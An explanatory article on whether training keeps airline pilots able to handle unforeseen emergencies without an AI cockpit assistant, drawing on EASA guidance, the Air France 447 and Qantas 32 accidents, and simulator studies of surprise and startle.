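# Training pilots to handle unforeseen events without an AI assistant

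## Cockpit assistants and the argument for training as a safeguard

An AI assistant in an airliner cockpit uses machine learning or a language model to inform, warn or advise the crew, who still make the decisions. Aircraft makers, avionics firms and research institutes are developing assistants that diagnose faults, compare diversion airports and suggest what to do next. An assistant can break down, lose its data or give bad advice, and the crew then has to manage without it. How well they do so depends partly on their training. Airlines train crews for many emergencies by rehearsing them, but unforeseen events are harder to rehearse. These are situations for which the crew has no practised response, because they are new, combine several failures or appear in an unfamiliar form.

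### How pilots and machines share the work

A captain and a first officer fly an airliner together. On each flight, one is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who works the radio, reads the checklists, and watches the instruments and the pilot flying. They usually swap these roles from flight to flight, but the captain always stays in command. This division lets one pilot keep flying while the other deals with a fault. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became so absorbed in a landing-gear light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending until it was about to hit the Florida Everglades.

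Older automation already does much of the routine work. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, a height or a rate of descent, or to follow a programmed route. The flight director calculates the same steering but only displays it, as bars or a symbol on the main flight display, for a pilot flying by hand to follow. Flying by the basic instruments with both off is called raw data flying. The flight management computer holds the route, the aircraft's weight and its performance figures. From these it calculates the descent path, the arrival time and the fuel left at each point, and it feeds targets to the autopilot. The alerting system compares sensor readings with fixed limits. When a reading goes outside them, the system sounds a tone and displays a message, ranked by urgency, and on many aircraft brings up the matching checklist.

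Suppose one of the hydraulic systems, which power the flight controls, landing gear and brakes, loses its fluid an hour from the destination. The alerting system displays the low pressure, and the crew works through the checklist for it. The autopilot keeps flying the route, and the flight management computer calculates the time and fuel needed to reach any airport the crew enters. The crew has to work out the rest. The brakes will be weaker, so the landing needs a longer runway. The longest runway nearby has a strong crosswind, and reaching the airport with better weather would take another twenty minutes of fuel. The crew also has to judge whether the leak explains an odd vibration that began earlier.

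An AI assistant could propose a single cause for several symptoms, compare candidate airports by their runways, weather and the fuel needed to reach them, and recommend one. The alerting system is also decision support, in the broad sense of any system, AI or not, that helps a crew diagnose a problem or choose an action. But engineers specified in advance every condition that triggers an alert, whereas a learned model produces an answer even for combinations that nobody listed. This makes it attractive in an unforeseen event, but it also means nobody can be sure beforehand that the answer will be right. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA (2026)), warns that systems which learn from data may be sensitive to changes in operating context, and that people may trust their outputs too much or too little.

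### Which assistants exist in 2026

The airliner assistants whose developers have disclosed their status are prototypes, trials or plans. Perhaps the broadest is AIR-DA, the Airborne Digital Assistant, which Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed in the EU-funded JARVIS project. According to the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025), AIR-DA follows the pilots' radio exchanges with air traffic control during taxi and take-off and helps them with instructions and clearances. In cruise it helps them stay aware of the situation and make decisions, and towards the end of the flight it helps them prepare the arrival and landing. DLR tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a simulator in autumn 2025. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, the project aimed to bring AIR-DA to technology readiness level 4. On the nine-level scale that European research programmes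 use, level 4 means that a technology works in the laboratory, and certification and airline service are several levels higher.

FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, has a narrower purpose. It is named after a decision routine that many European airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the software helps crews organise operational information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and that EASA picked it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries to a competition in September 2026. Being a finalist does not mean it is approved for use in flight. In its pitch to investors, Kairós Aeroespacial describes a modular product that works with electronic flight bags, the tablets on which pilots carry charts and manuals, and cites validation in its own Airbus A350 simulator.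 The company also expects the software to become a standard tool in pilot training. This could help or hinder a crew that must one day decide without it, because pilots may learn the routine if the software coaches them through it and is then withdrawn, but may learn only to consult the software if it is always on.

The Lufthansa Group's language-model assistant is often mentioned alongside cockpit assistants, though it may not be meant for the cockpit. Lufthansa studied it with EASA under an Innovation Partnership Contract, an arrangement for exploring a technology before anyone applies for approval, and presented the work at the agency's conference in August 2025 (EASA, 2025). The conference agenda calls the talk an "investigation" of a troubleshooting assistant (EASA, 2025). *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide deck by Waller, an EASA representative, lists troubleshooting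 support under aircraft maintenance, beside visual inspection, so the likely user is a mechanic at the gate looking for the cause of a fault. A cockpit version would perform the same task, reasoning from symptoms to a cause, under time pressure.

In May, Airbus (2026) signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral AI that covers everything from initial design to on-board capabilities. Pilot assistance is one of the first intended uses, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026). Stanford University (2026) describes a research system, an AI copilot that helps pilots diagnose problems and respond faster in emergencies. Its developer tested it in a simulator, and it then flew in a Learjet 25, a small business jet, as part of a project by test-pilot students.

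Several research prototypes deal with a single phase or problem:

- *FOCUS* (2024) presents a companion for pilots whom a sudden event has shaken. One function helps them bring their stress down and the other helps them rebuild a picture of the situation. Five professional pilots tried it in an A320 simulator, on two scenarios.
- Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) put an assistant for stabilised approaches (arriving near the runway at the right speed, height and configuration) into a research simulator in Munich and ran exercises with several airline pilots.
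- *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (2024) describes an assistant for rerouting or diverting round bad weather. The pilot states a goal, such as passenger comfort or the airline's profit, and the pilot and the system negotiate a route from there.
- DLR's *IPAS assistance system supports pilots in the cockpit* describes an AI that sifts large volumes of information and prepares the relevant part for a decision.

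AI assistants are further along in small private aircraft than in airliners. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) found more than a dozen companies working on AI products for cockpits. Some of the products for general aviation are already on the market, including PilotEye, which uses cameras to spot collision hazards. General aviation has different rules from airlines, and its pilots often fly alone, so these products are weak evidence about what airline crews will get or when.

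### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts these systems by who decides and who acts. EASA's concept paper of March 2024, its guidance on machine learning, distinguishes three levels:

- Level 1, assistance: the system offers information or suggestions, and the human takes every decision and carries out every action.
- Level 2, teaming: the system may choose and carry out some actions itself, while the human oversees it and can override it at any time.
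- Level 3, advanced automation: the system has full authority to decide and act, with a human monitoring from a distance or not involved at all.

An AI assistant, as the term is used here, belongs to Level 1. FOR-DEC AI fits this level as its maker, Kairós, describes it, with the pilot remaining the decision-maker. EASA divides Level 1 into plain augmentation (1A) and help in choosing a decision or action (1B), and dependence is a greater worry with 1B. The 2024 paper gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only. EASA (2026) extended it to Level 3 in a draft published for comment in June. As of September 2026, the agency had not yet answered the public comments on its first proposed AI rules, from November 2025.

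Certification engineers grade each piece of hardware or software by how bad the result could be if it failed, from A, where failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to the same 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept machine learning trained on labelled examples only below grades A and B, and models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at grade D. How serious a failure is also depends on the crew. Bad advice about a diversion airport is a nuisance if the pilots spot it and can work out a better choice, but much more serious if they can't. An applicant who wants a low grade for a system that gives such advice therefore seems bound to assume something about what pilots can do unaided.

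### Simulators, drills, checklists and checks

Pilots maintain their ability to handle unforeseen events without an AI assistant mostly through training on the ground. A full-flight simulator is a copy of one aircraft type's cockpit on a moving platform, with a projected outside view and software that reproduces the aircraft's handling and system failures. A session commonly lasts about four hours. Two pilots sit in their normal seats, and an instructor behind them sets the weather, plays the part of air traffic control and triggers failures from a panel. Afterwards the three go over what happened.

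A drill is a short, fixed sequence of actions that pilots practise until they can do it quickly and in order, partly from memory. For example, if the cabin loses pressure at cruising height, they put on oxygen masks, check that they can hear each other and start descending before anyone opens a manual. A checklist is a written list, on paper or on a screen. Normal checklists confirm that the crew has set the aircraft up properly for the next phase, such as landing. Abnormal checklists take the crew through a particular fault step by step, often with branches. Drills and checklists work only if the crew can tell which one applies. If an event matches none of them, or several at once, the pilots have to work out what to do themselves.

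Recurrent training and checks are periodic simulator sessions in which qualified pilots practise and are assessed. In training, the instructor can stop the exercise, explain and let the crew try again. In a check, an examiner judges whether the pilot meets the standard, and a pilot who fails has to retrain and pass before flying passengers again. Instructors and examiners therefore have the same few hours to refresh everyone's skills and find the pilots whose skills have slipped.

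### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this practice matters more as machines improve. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about the operators of industrial plants, she argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks are rare and difficult, and the operator gets little practice for them because the machine does the everyday work. Even an experienced operator may have lost the necessary skills by the time something goes wrong.

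Bainbridge applied this to thinking as well as to manual skills. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they build a working picture of a process by controlling it over time, so someone who takes over suddenly lacks both the practice and the picture. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She also noted that simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses.

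Airline pilots get more practice than the control-room operators Bainbridge had in mind. They still fly most take-offs and many landings by hand, and the rules require regular simulator training. But older cockpit automation mostly took over steering and calculation, so crews still had to work out what was wrong and where to go. An assistant that diagnoses problems and compares options takes over some of that work too. If Bainbridge was right, crews would then also get less practice in the judgement they need to handle unforeseen events.

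### The argument in five premises

People who rely on training as a safeguard can grant all of this and still reply that practice is the cure. An airline may fit an assistant that sometimes fails, they can say, because the crew can do the job without it and training keeps them able to. For that conclusion to follow, five things have to be true:

1. Practice keeps alive the skills that the assistant would otherwise exercise.
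2. Those skills carry over to events that nobody has rehearsed.
3. Crews notice in time that the assistant is missing or wrong.
4. Recurrent training and checks really supply this practice, and reveal who lacks it.
5. The evidence is good enough to count the crew as a backup.

Premise 1 is easy to accept in general but harder to accept for specific skills. A pilot who practises raw data flying every month keeps a feel for the controls. But that practice does little for a pilot who has let software compare diversion airports for five years and now has to gather the weather, work out the fuel and weigh the options with a colleague. Pilots need to practise the specific tasks that the assistant has taken over. In a survey that EASA released in 2025, aviation professionals were concerned that human knowledge and abilities could degrade if AI took over tasks wholly or partly. A survey of concerns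 can't show how fast that would happen, or which skills would be affected.

The argument depends most on premise 2, because an airline can't rehearse an unforeseen event. It can only rehearse other events and hope for transfer, meaning that what pilots learn in one situation improves how they perform in a different one. Practising engine fires surely makes pilots better at handling them, but experiments have to settle whether it also makes them better at handling a failure that only looks like an engine fire.

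A crew can satisfy both of those premises and still fail on premise 3. A fluent, plausible but wrong diagnosis is harder to notice than a blank screen, and pilots who accept it never use the skills they have kept. EASA recognises the general difficulty in its human-factors guidance, where it tells other regulators that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Premise 4 concerns institutions. Simulator hours are limited, so every new exercise competes with existing ones for time. Examiners also can't tell which pilots would struggle without the assistant if it works perfectly throughout a check. If this premise fails, an airline can fix the problem with time and money. It is less clear that they could fix a failure of transfer.

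Premise 5 is about whether anyone knows that crews are a good backup. They might be an excellent one without anyone having shown it, but a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate) has to show it. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations". An applicant who answers that the pilots are well trained has restated the first four premises without giving evidence for them.

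The case for building cockpit assistants is in slight tension with the argument that training is a safeguard. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory where the AI copilot originated, told Stanford University that pilots train intensely for emergencies and yet many mishaps stem from human error. That is a fair reason to want an assistant, but also a reason to be careful about relying on the same trained pilots to guard against the assistant's failures. The two positions are compatible, since a crew can be adequate alone and better with help, but someone has to show that the crew is still adequate alone after years of working with an assistant.

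The size of the crew also matters. The JARVIS coordinator, Stefano Riverso of Collins Aerospace, says in CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation* that the project's assistants "don't replace humans", but the project's own description on CORDIS presents AIR-DA as an enabler of reduced-crew and single-pilot operations. A single pilot would have no pilot monitoring to question a wrong diagnosis, and would have to fly the aircraft while thinking through the problem. Premise 3 would then rest on that one person.

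## Unforeseen events, surprise and startle

Whether training can protect crews in unforeseen events depends partly on what the events are. Many of the failures that would most frighten passengers are not unforeseen, because crews have practised them dozens of times.

### What makes an event unforeseen

An abnormal event is a departure from normal operation, such as the loss of one electrical generator, that requires a special procedure. An emergency endangers the people on board and requires the crew to act quickly. Both terms describe the aircraft's situation, but whether an event is unforeseen depends on what the crew has practised. Every airline pilot has a drill for an engine fire, which is an emergency, but there may be no drill that fits a faint smell that comes and goes, even though the smell may turn out to be harmless.

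An unexpected event is also different from an unforeseen one. *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures* (Cruit, Kochan et al., 2022) calls an event unexpected if it conflicts with what the pilot had reason to expect, even if it is normal or frequent. A last-minute change of runway is unexpected, for example, but pilots deal with it routinely. The paper uses "ill-defined event" for a situation with no alert or no checklist, such as a combination of factors that doesn't seem to make sense, and this is much closer to an unforeseen event. An instructor can make any rehearsed failure unexpected by not announcing it. The crew then practises being surprised, but once they recognise the failure they can fall back on a drill, which they couldn't do in an unforeseen event.

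An engine failure at take-off is the clearest case of a rehearsed failure. Pilots practise it repeatedly in the simulator. If the engine fails below a speed calculated for that take-off, they stop on the runway. Above that speed, they continue the take-off, keep the aircraft straight with the rudder, climb away at a set speed and deal with the engine later. On a real flight the timing is unexpected, but the crew knows what to do. The event becomes unforeseen only if the failure also causes other damage.

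On 4 November 2010, the crew of Qantas flight 32 faced a combination of failures that nobody had rehearsed, although most of the individual faults had a checklist. A few minutes after the Airbus A380 left Singapore, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst, and the fragments cut through wiring, hydraulic lines and fuel tanks in the wing. According to the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the procedures that the alerting system displayed. When the pilots entered the failures into the software that calculates landing distance, it gave no result. They knew the runway was dry, so they removed the entries that applied only to a wet one, and the software then calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. They landed safely nearly two hours after take-off, with 469 people on board.

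Their decision support had failed at an important moment, but they knew enough about the calculation to repair it. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for EASA, cites the crew's self-control and teamwork as a sign that there are effective ways to manage surprise. The case is encouraging, but the crew had unusual advantages. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two senior captains there for a check flight, and the aircraft remained controllable, so they had time to think.

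### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had much less time. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. France's accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders in its final report of 2012. The times are in UTC:

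- **02:10:05.** Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took over by hand. The flight-control computers switched to a mode that no longer prevents a stall, the condition in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.
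- **The next half-minute.** He made large movements to stop the aircraft rolling and also pulled the nose up, so it began to climb and lose speed. A stall warning sounded briefly. The other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds, and later told him to go back down. Neither of them called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed.
- **02:10:51.** By now the left-hand airspeed display was working again, but the aircraft had slowed, and the stall warning returned. The pilot flying selected full thrust and went on pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.
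- **02:11:42.** The captain came back. A few seconds later the stall warning stopped, after 54 seconds. The aircraft was still stalled, but the measured speeds had fallen so low that the computers rejected them as invalid, and this also silenced the warning.
- **About half a minute later.** The pilot flying pushed the nose down for a moment. This was the correct response, but it made the speed readings valid again and so brought the warning back.
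- **02:14:28.** The aircraft hit the sea with its nose still raised. All 228 people on board died.

Airbus already had a procedure for the original failure, and other crews had met blocked probes at cruising height. But the BEA found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in either that procedure or flying by hand. For them, it was a known failure in an unfamiliar form. Within about a minute, their own control inputs had caused a second, worse event, a full stall from cruising height.

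A manufacturer can foresee an event that the crew does not. An airline can fix this by adding the event to its simulator programme, and often does so after an accident. Crews can then rehearse that event, but this can't prepare them for one that nobody has thought to add.

### Surprise and startle

The BEA thought that the co-pilots had managed the startle effect poorly and that this had weakened their teamwork. Investigators and pilots often use "startle" loosely for the whole experience of being caught off guard, but researchers distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is the brief reflex and stress reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a bang. Surprise is the mismatch between what a pilot expected and what is happening, which forces the pilot to reinterpret the situation.

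Surprise and startle can each occur without the other. A fuel leak that shows up slowly on the gauges may surprise a crew without startling anyone. A lightning strike may startle pilots who have been watching the storm and are not very surprised. Most surprises in flight are trivial. NLR gives the example of a controller asking for a slightly different speed on the approach.

A startled pilot needs to calm down, which may take only a few breaths, while a surprised pilot needs to find out what is going on. Being calm may help with that but isn't enough.

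*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a model of how surprise and startle affect pilots. The model builds on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of sensemaking, which means fitting information into an understanding of the situation. Klein and colleagues call this understanding a frame, a linked set of knowledge and procedures. People interpret new information within the active frame. For example, a pilot descending towards an airport expects the altitude to fall and would be alarmed if it rose.

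Suppose the indicated airspeed begins to drop in cruise. The pilot's current frame is that the aircraft is flying normally, so the pilot may first attribute the drop to a change in the wind. If the speed keeps dropping, the pilot begins to doubt this frame and looks for another. An engine may be losing thrust, in which case the engine readings should also have changed. Or the airspeed reading may be wrong, in which case the thrust, the pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and the altitude should all be normal. The pilot checks these readings, adopts the frame that fits them, and uses the right procedure for it. Landman and colleagues call this change of frame "reframing".

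Reframing takes deliberate reasoning, which stress disrupts. Stress takes up working memory, the small store in which people hold and compare information. It also weakens their control over their attention, so a loud warning may capture it when they need to look elsewhere. A pilot who has lost one frame and not found another may no longer know which readings matter. The pilot may then stay confused, or seize on a new frame that is also wrong. According to *Keep Calm and Reframe*, by Landman, Groen and colleagues, even a minor surprise can make people react by reflex rather than analysis.

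The final minutes of flight 447 fit this account well. The BEA gave as one possible reason for the crew not recognising the stall that they confused it with flying too fast, which can also make the aircraft shake. A pilot who believes the aircraft is too fast has reason to raise the nose and to distrust a stall warning. The warning may then have made things worse, because it stopped in the deepest part of the stall and came back when the nose went down. The BEA also thought that the flight director's bars, which disappeared and reappeared several times, may have led the crew to believe that their inputs were correct. But this is a reconstruction from recordings, and nobody can check what the pilots believed.

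A diagnostic AI assistant would offer the crew a frame. In the first seconds of flight 447, a message that the speeds were unreliable and that the crew should hold a known pitch and thrust might have been what the co-pilots needed. If the diagnosis is wrong, though, the crew will interpret later readings in light of it and will have to reframe against advice that sounds confident. If the assistant fails during the event, the pilots may have to find a frame themselves after relying on it to supply one. These are inferences from the model, since none of the experiments below involved an AI assistant.

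### What surprise does to a practised skill

The best direct evidence on surprise comes from a simulator experiment reported in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Landman, Groen and colleagues put 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, through the same stall twice. The pilots had just been briefed on the recovery procedure and had practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls, repeating the last one until they got it right.

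In one run, the pilots knew that a stall would come when they crossed a landmark. In the other, the researchers led them to believe that the stall exercises were over and a new part of the session, on illusions of balance, had begun. They then asked the pilots to rate how sick they felt on a scale mounted low in the cockpit, and triggered the stall as the pilots looked away. In both runs, a sudden tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose up. Half the pilots did the surprise run first.

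The researchers scored the pilots on four criteria for the recovery procedure. When the pilots expected the stall, 16 of the 20 correctly began by pushing the nose down, but only 6 did so when it surprised them. When surprised, fewer pilots also disconnected the automatic thrust early enough (6 instead of 11), pulled out without another stall warning (5 instead of 10), and used the trim to help (3 instead of 9). Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, six met the same number, and none met more.

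The pilots' first reaction also took about four seconds instead of two, though some of that delay must come from looking away. They rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10, against 1.4 in the expected run. Their anxiety ratings did not differ significantly. The mismatch therefore seems to have caused most of the drop in performance, with stress adding little. Stress would presumably add much more in a real stall with passengers on board.

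These results have two limitations. All the pilots recovered without a dramatic loss of height, so their errors were only departures from good technique. Many also missed criteria even when they expected the event, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that pilots trained to full proficiency might have been less affected by the surprise.

The stall was also not an unforeseen event, because the pilots had practised the correct recovery minutes earlier. The experiment therefore shows how surprise can impair a skill that pilots already have and need. In an unforeseen event, they would have to cope with the same surprise and also work out which skill to use.

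### Alerts, experience and urgency

In *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave eight test pilots and eight airline pilots three problems in an A320 simulator. Two of the problems came with an alert, and neither showed a statistically significant difference in response time between the groups. The test pilots took 4.0 seconds to respond to a wind shear warning, which signals a sudden change in the wind, and the airline pilots took 4.1. When the trim on the tail failed, the test pilots took 5.5 seconds and the airline pilots took 4.9.

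The third problem was unreliable airspeed at 5,000 feet during the climb. The same type of failure began the Air France accident. There was no alert, so the pilots had to notice that the speed did not match what the aircraft was doing. The airline pilots took an average of 43 seconds from the start of the failure to level the aircraft, compared with 23 seconds for the test pilots, and strayed further from the correct pitch in the climb that followed.

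Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage to the test pilots' work, which regularly exposes them to uncertain conditions. But the test pilots also had more experience, about 10,700 flying hours on average against 7,300, and had passed a demanding selection process and a year-long course. Eight pilots in each group are too few to separate these explanations. The gap in reaction time appeared only when there was no alert. This is probably the more useful result for cockpit assistants, because an assistant can also go wrong without warning.

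Urgency also matters, though the evidence on it is weaker. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, tested trainees with about 240 flying hours. They expressed each trainee's average deviations from the target heading, altitude and speed as fractions of those targets and added the three, so a score of 0.10 means the deviations sum to 10 per cent.

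In a single-engine simulator, 27 trainees scored 0.064 when part of the display failed for 30 seconds and 0.073 when a sudden tailwind stalled the aircraft. Their heart rate and anxiety were about the same in both cases. In a twin-engine simulator, 25 trainees scored 0.040 both on a normal flight and with a display failure. When an engine failed, their score rose to 0.194, their heart rate rose by about six beats a minute, and their anxiety rose.

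Peng and colleagues conclude that familiarity protects pilots, since the trainees knew the single-engine aircraft better. The experiments can't show that, because the second one changed the aircraft, the type of urgent failure and the group of trainees at once. An engine failure in a twin also pulls the aircraft off its heading and slows it, so part of the higher score may reflect the aircraft's behaviour rather than the trainee's state of mind. The results do suggest that a minor, slow problem need not disturb even an inexperienced pilot much.

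### What pilots say about unexpected events

Airline pilots are fairly confident about handling unforeseen events. In a project funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Cruit and colleagues interviewed 50 of them by video for about an hour each. Many were instructors or examiners, and they had been flying for an average of 25 years. The events that had surprised them most were aircraft system failures, followed by weather and other hazards outside the aircraft, and the behaviour of crew or passengers.

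The pilots said they cope by following the old rule "aviate, navigate, communicate", which means flying the aircraft first, then working out where to go, then talking. They also use checklists, get help from colleagues, and "wind the clock" (deliberately slow down to think). When no procedure fitted, they adapted one they knew, reasoned from their knowledge of the aircraft's systems, or looked for a similar case in their own past. One pilot had traced smoke to an electrical fire because of an earlier experience with one.

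Most of these pilots thought that pilots handle unexpected events well, though some better than others. They also rated themselves highly on questionnaires about confidence and flexible thinking, with averages above 4 out of 5. As Cruit and colleagues point out, these are opinions, not measurements of performance. Such accounts also come only from pilots who survived the events they describe. In the 2017 stall experiment, most of the pilots did worse when surprised, even though they were also experienced.

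The interviews are still useful as a description of what pilots try to do. Adapting a known procedure and reasoning from knowledge of the systems, as the Qantas crew did, both depend on what a pilot can recall and work out without help. Cruit and colleagues did not think their findings were enough to recommend any particular training method for testing. The pilots wanted more simulator time, with events that really surprise them.

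### Routines for any surprise

If pilots can't rehearse every event, an airline might instead teach them a routine for recovering from any surprise. NLR argues for this because the possible sources of surprise are unlimited and nobody always has the right expectations. Another approach is varied practice, in which instructors keep changing the problems, and it can be combined with a routine.

Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a routine with four steps, which form the word COOL:

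- **Calm down:** take a deep breath, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
- **Observe:** call out the basic readings, such as pitch, speed and altitude, and what the aircraft is doing, before trying to explain any of it.
- **Outline:** say what the problem seems to be. If the cause is unclear, describe the behaviour, for example "controllability issue in pitch".
- **Lead:** make a plan and carry it out.

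Twelve airline pilots learned the routine in a ten-minute briefing and practised it in five simulator flights. The researchers told them that flying the aircraft always came first. Twelve other pilots flew the same practice flights without the routine. All 24 then flew alone in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft and met four problems: a wing flap that stuck on one side, cargo that broke loose at take-off and slid towards the tail, a bird strike that set off a false stall warning, and an airspeed reading that slowly drifted away from the true speed.

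The researchers scored each pilot against a list of good responses. These are the average shares of them that each group achieved:

| Part of the task | Trained in the routine | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate handling of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis of the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions afterwards | 60% | 34% |

The trained pilots made significantly better decisions. For example, they were more likely to set the aircraft up early for landing or to fly higher to leave a margin. But they were no better at finding out what was wrong, and none of the 24 pilots identified the shifted cargo. A pilot who knows only that the nose tends to rise can still choose to land without extra flap, and the Outline step allows for that. For unforeseen events, this improvement in decisions without a diagnosis may be the experiment's most encouraging result, because a crew may not find the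 cause in time.

The training also led to poorer flying in the first moments. All 12 untrained pilots stopped the aircraft from rolling too far when the flap stuck, but only 8 of the trained ones did. After the cargo shifted, at least five trained pilots began calling out readings before they had brought the nose back down. Landman and colleagues did not measure how long the routine delayed the pilots, but some were plainly spending time on it when they should have been flying. The trained pilots had just learned the routine and knew that the researchers were interested in it, which may have made them too eager to use it.

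Several of the pilots suggested that in an airliner, one pilot could fly while the other observes. This might remove much of the drawback, but the experiment didn't test it, because its pilots flew alone. The tests also came right after the practice flights, so nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain six months later.

Flight Safety Foundation describes a different routine, in which the crew brings the nose to the horizon, sets the power to 80 per cent and levels the wings before analysing the problem. Putting these actions first would address the main weakness of COOL, at least where those settings are safe for the aircraft.

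### EASA's startle study

The NLR study for EASA tested a similar idea with complete crews in airliner simulators. NLR and the airline KLM trained 44 KLM pilots, who flew either the Boeing 737 or the 747. The training took about three hours, half in a classroom and half in the simulator, so that it would fit into a normal recurrent session.

The steps of the routine were called "unload, roll, power", words KLM pilots already used for recovering an aircraft from a dangerous attitude. For other airlines, NLR suggested "relax, observe, confirm". The pilots first push their backs into the seat, breathe slowly, tense and release their muscles, and ask each other, by name, how they are doing. Each then says what he or she sees, hears, feels and smells, without interpreting it. They decide what the situation is only after that, and ask themselves whether information is missing or contradictory and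 whether their assumptions are right. NLR excluded situations in which pilots must act at once because the aircraft's path is not under control or because the crew's own safety is at immediate risk, as in a sudden loss of cabin pressure.

The training included deliberately varied surprises. In one exercise, the pilot monitoring acted confused and proposed starting the descent too early. In another, birds damaged both engines after take-off.

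Nineteen of the pilots had a scored test flight before any training. In that flight, 8 called out what they observed before interpreting it, and after the full course 16 did. This was the only improvement that NLR found statistically significant. The number whom the instructors judged to have stayed calm fell from 17 to 15. Across all the pilots, the share who used the breathing technique fell from 71 per cent after the classroom session to 50 per cent after the simulator coaching, so the habit did not seem to last.

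This is weaker evidence than the COOL experiment. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the test before training used a different failure from the one afterwards, so the second failure may simply have been easier to handle. Calling out observations was also part of the course. The result shows that pilots can learn to do this in three hours, but not that they then make better decisions, because most exercises stopped before the crew had to decide anything.

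KLM later adapted the routine for its own training. Follow-up research at an airline found that a short and simple version works best, according to Halldale's *First Look*, an article in the aviation training press. It also described a "startle paradox", in which the routine is hardest to carry out when pilots need it most. Crews may therefore have to practise it in difficult situations after learning it in easy ones.

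### FORDEC

Breathing and observing prepare a crew to decide, but they are not a method for choosing between options. FORDEC, the decision routine behind the FOR-DEC AI software, is meant for that. In the hydraulic failure described earlier, a crew would go through it roughly as follows:

1. **Facts:** one hydraulic system has lost its fluid, the brakes are weaker, and a vibration began before the leak.
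2. **Options:** land at the nearby airport with the longest runway, fly another twenty minutes to the one with better weather, or wait and investigate.
3. **Risks and benefits:** the long runway has a strong crosswind, and the other airport costs fuel and time with a fault that may be spreading.
4. **Decision:** the captain chooses, ideally after hearing the first officer's view.
5. **Execution:** the pilots divide the tasks and carry them out.
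6. **Check:** they ask whether the plan is working and whether the facts have changed, and if necessary they start again.

The routine slows the crew down before they commit to a plan and gives the first officer a chance to disagree. The last step is especially useful in an unforeseen event, where the first diagnosis may well be wrong. For instance, if the vibration gets worse after the crew has turned towards the more distant airport, the check should prompt them to question the whole plan.

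However, Landman and colleagues point out in the COOL study that FORDEC and similar routines begin with a diagnosis of the problem, which a startled or surprised pilot may be unable to make. A crew with the wrong frame can list the wrong facts and still complete all six steps in order. That is the argument for putting a short calming and observing routine before FORDEC. None of the experiments described here compared crews with and without FORDEC, so the case for it rests on its logic and on the experience of the airlines that use it.

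FORDEC also takes time. The Qantas crew could have gone through it several times. The Air France crew had less than a minute between the loss of the autopilot and the sustained stall warning, and in that time they needed to hold a safe pitch and thrust from memory.

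## What it means to depend on an assistant

Pilots who depend on an AI assistant may be unable to do a task without it, or they may never realise that they have to. The co-pilots of flight 447 knew at once that they had to fly by hand because the autopilot disconnected, but a crew whose assistant gives bad advice gets no such notice.

### Reliance, trust and skill

Relying on an assistant means acting on its output, or holding back because it has given none. Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, so a pilot with no time to check a system's output may follow it without trusting the system much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes over-reliance from trust in this way, and adds that people usually over-rely without meaning to.

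Over-reliance means following or waiting for a system when the crew's own information should have led them to act differently. Research on AI advice often uses a simpler test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance and any rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. The first definition suits a cockpit better. If a faulty sensor feeds the same believable but false reading to the assistant and the pilots' displays, a crew that follows the resulting advice is not over-reliant, because their own information gave them no reason to doubt it.

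Complacency means watching a system less closely than the risk calls for because you expect it to work. Aviation writers often use the word more broadly. The safety magazine AeroSafety World (2010) applied it to a pilot who over-relies on automation, trusts it too much and then fails to monitor it. That definition combines a behaviour, an attitude and a lapse of attention, so researchers cannot use it to study whether one leads to another.

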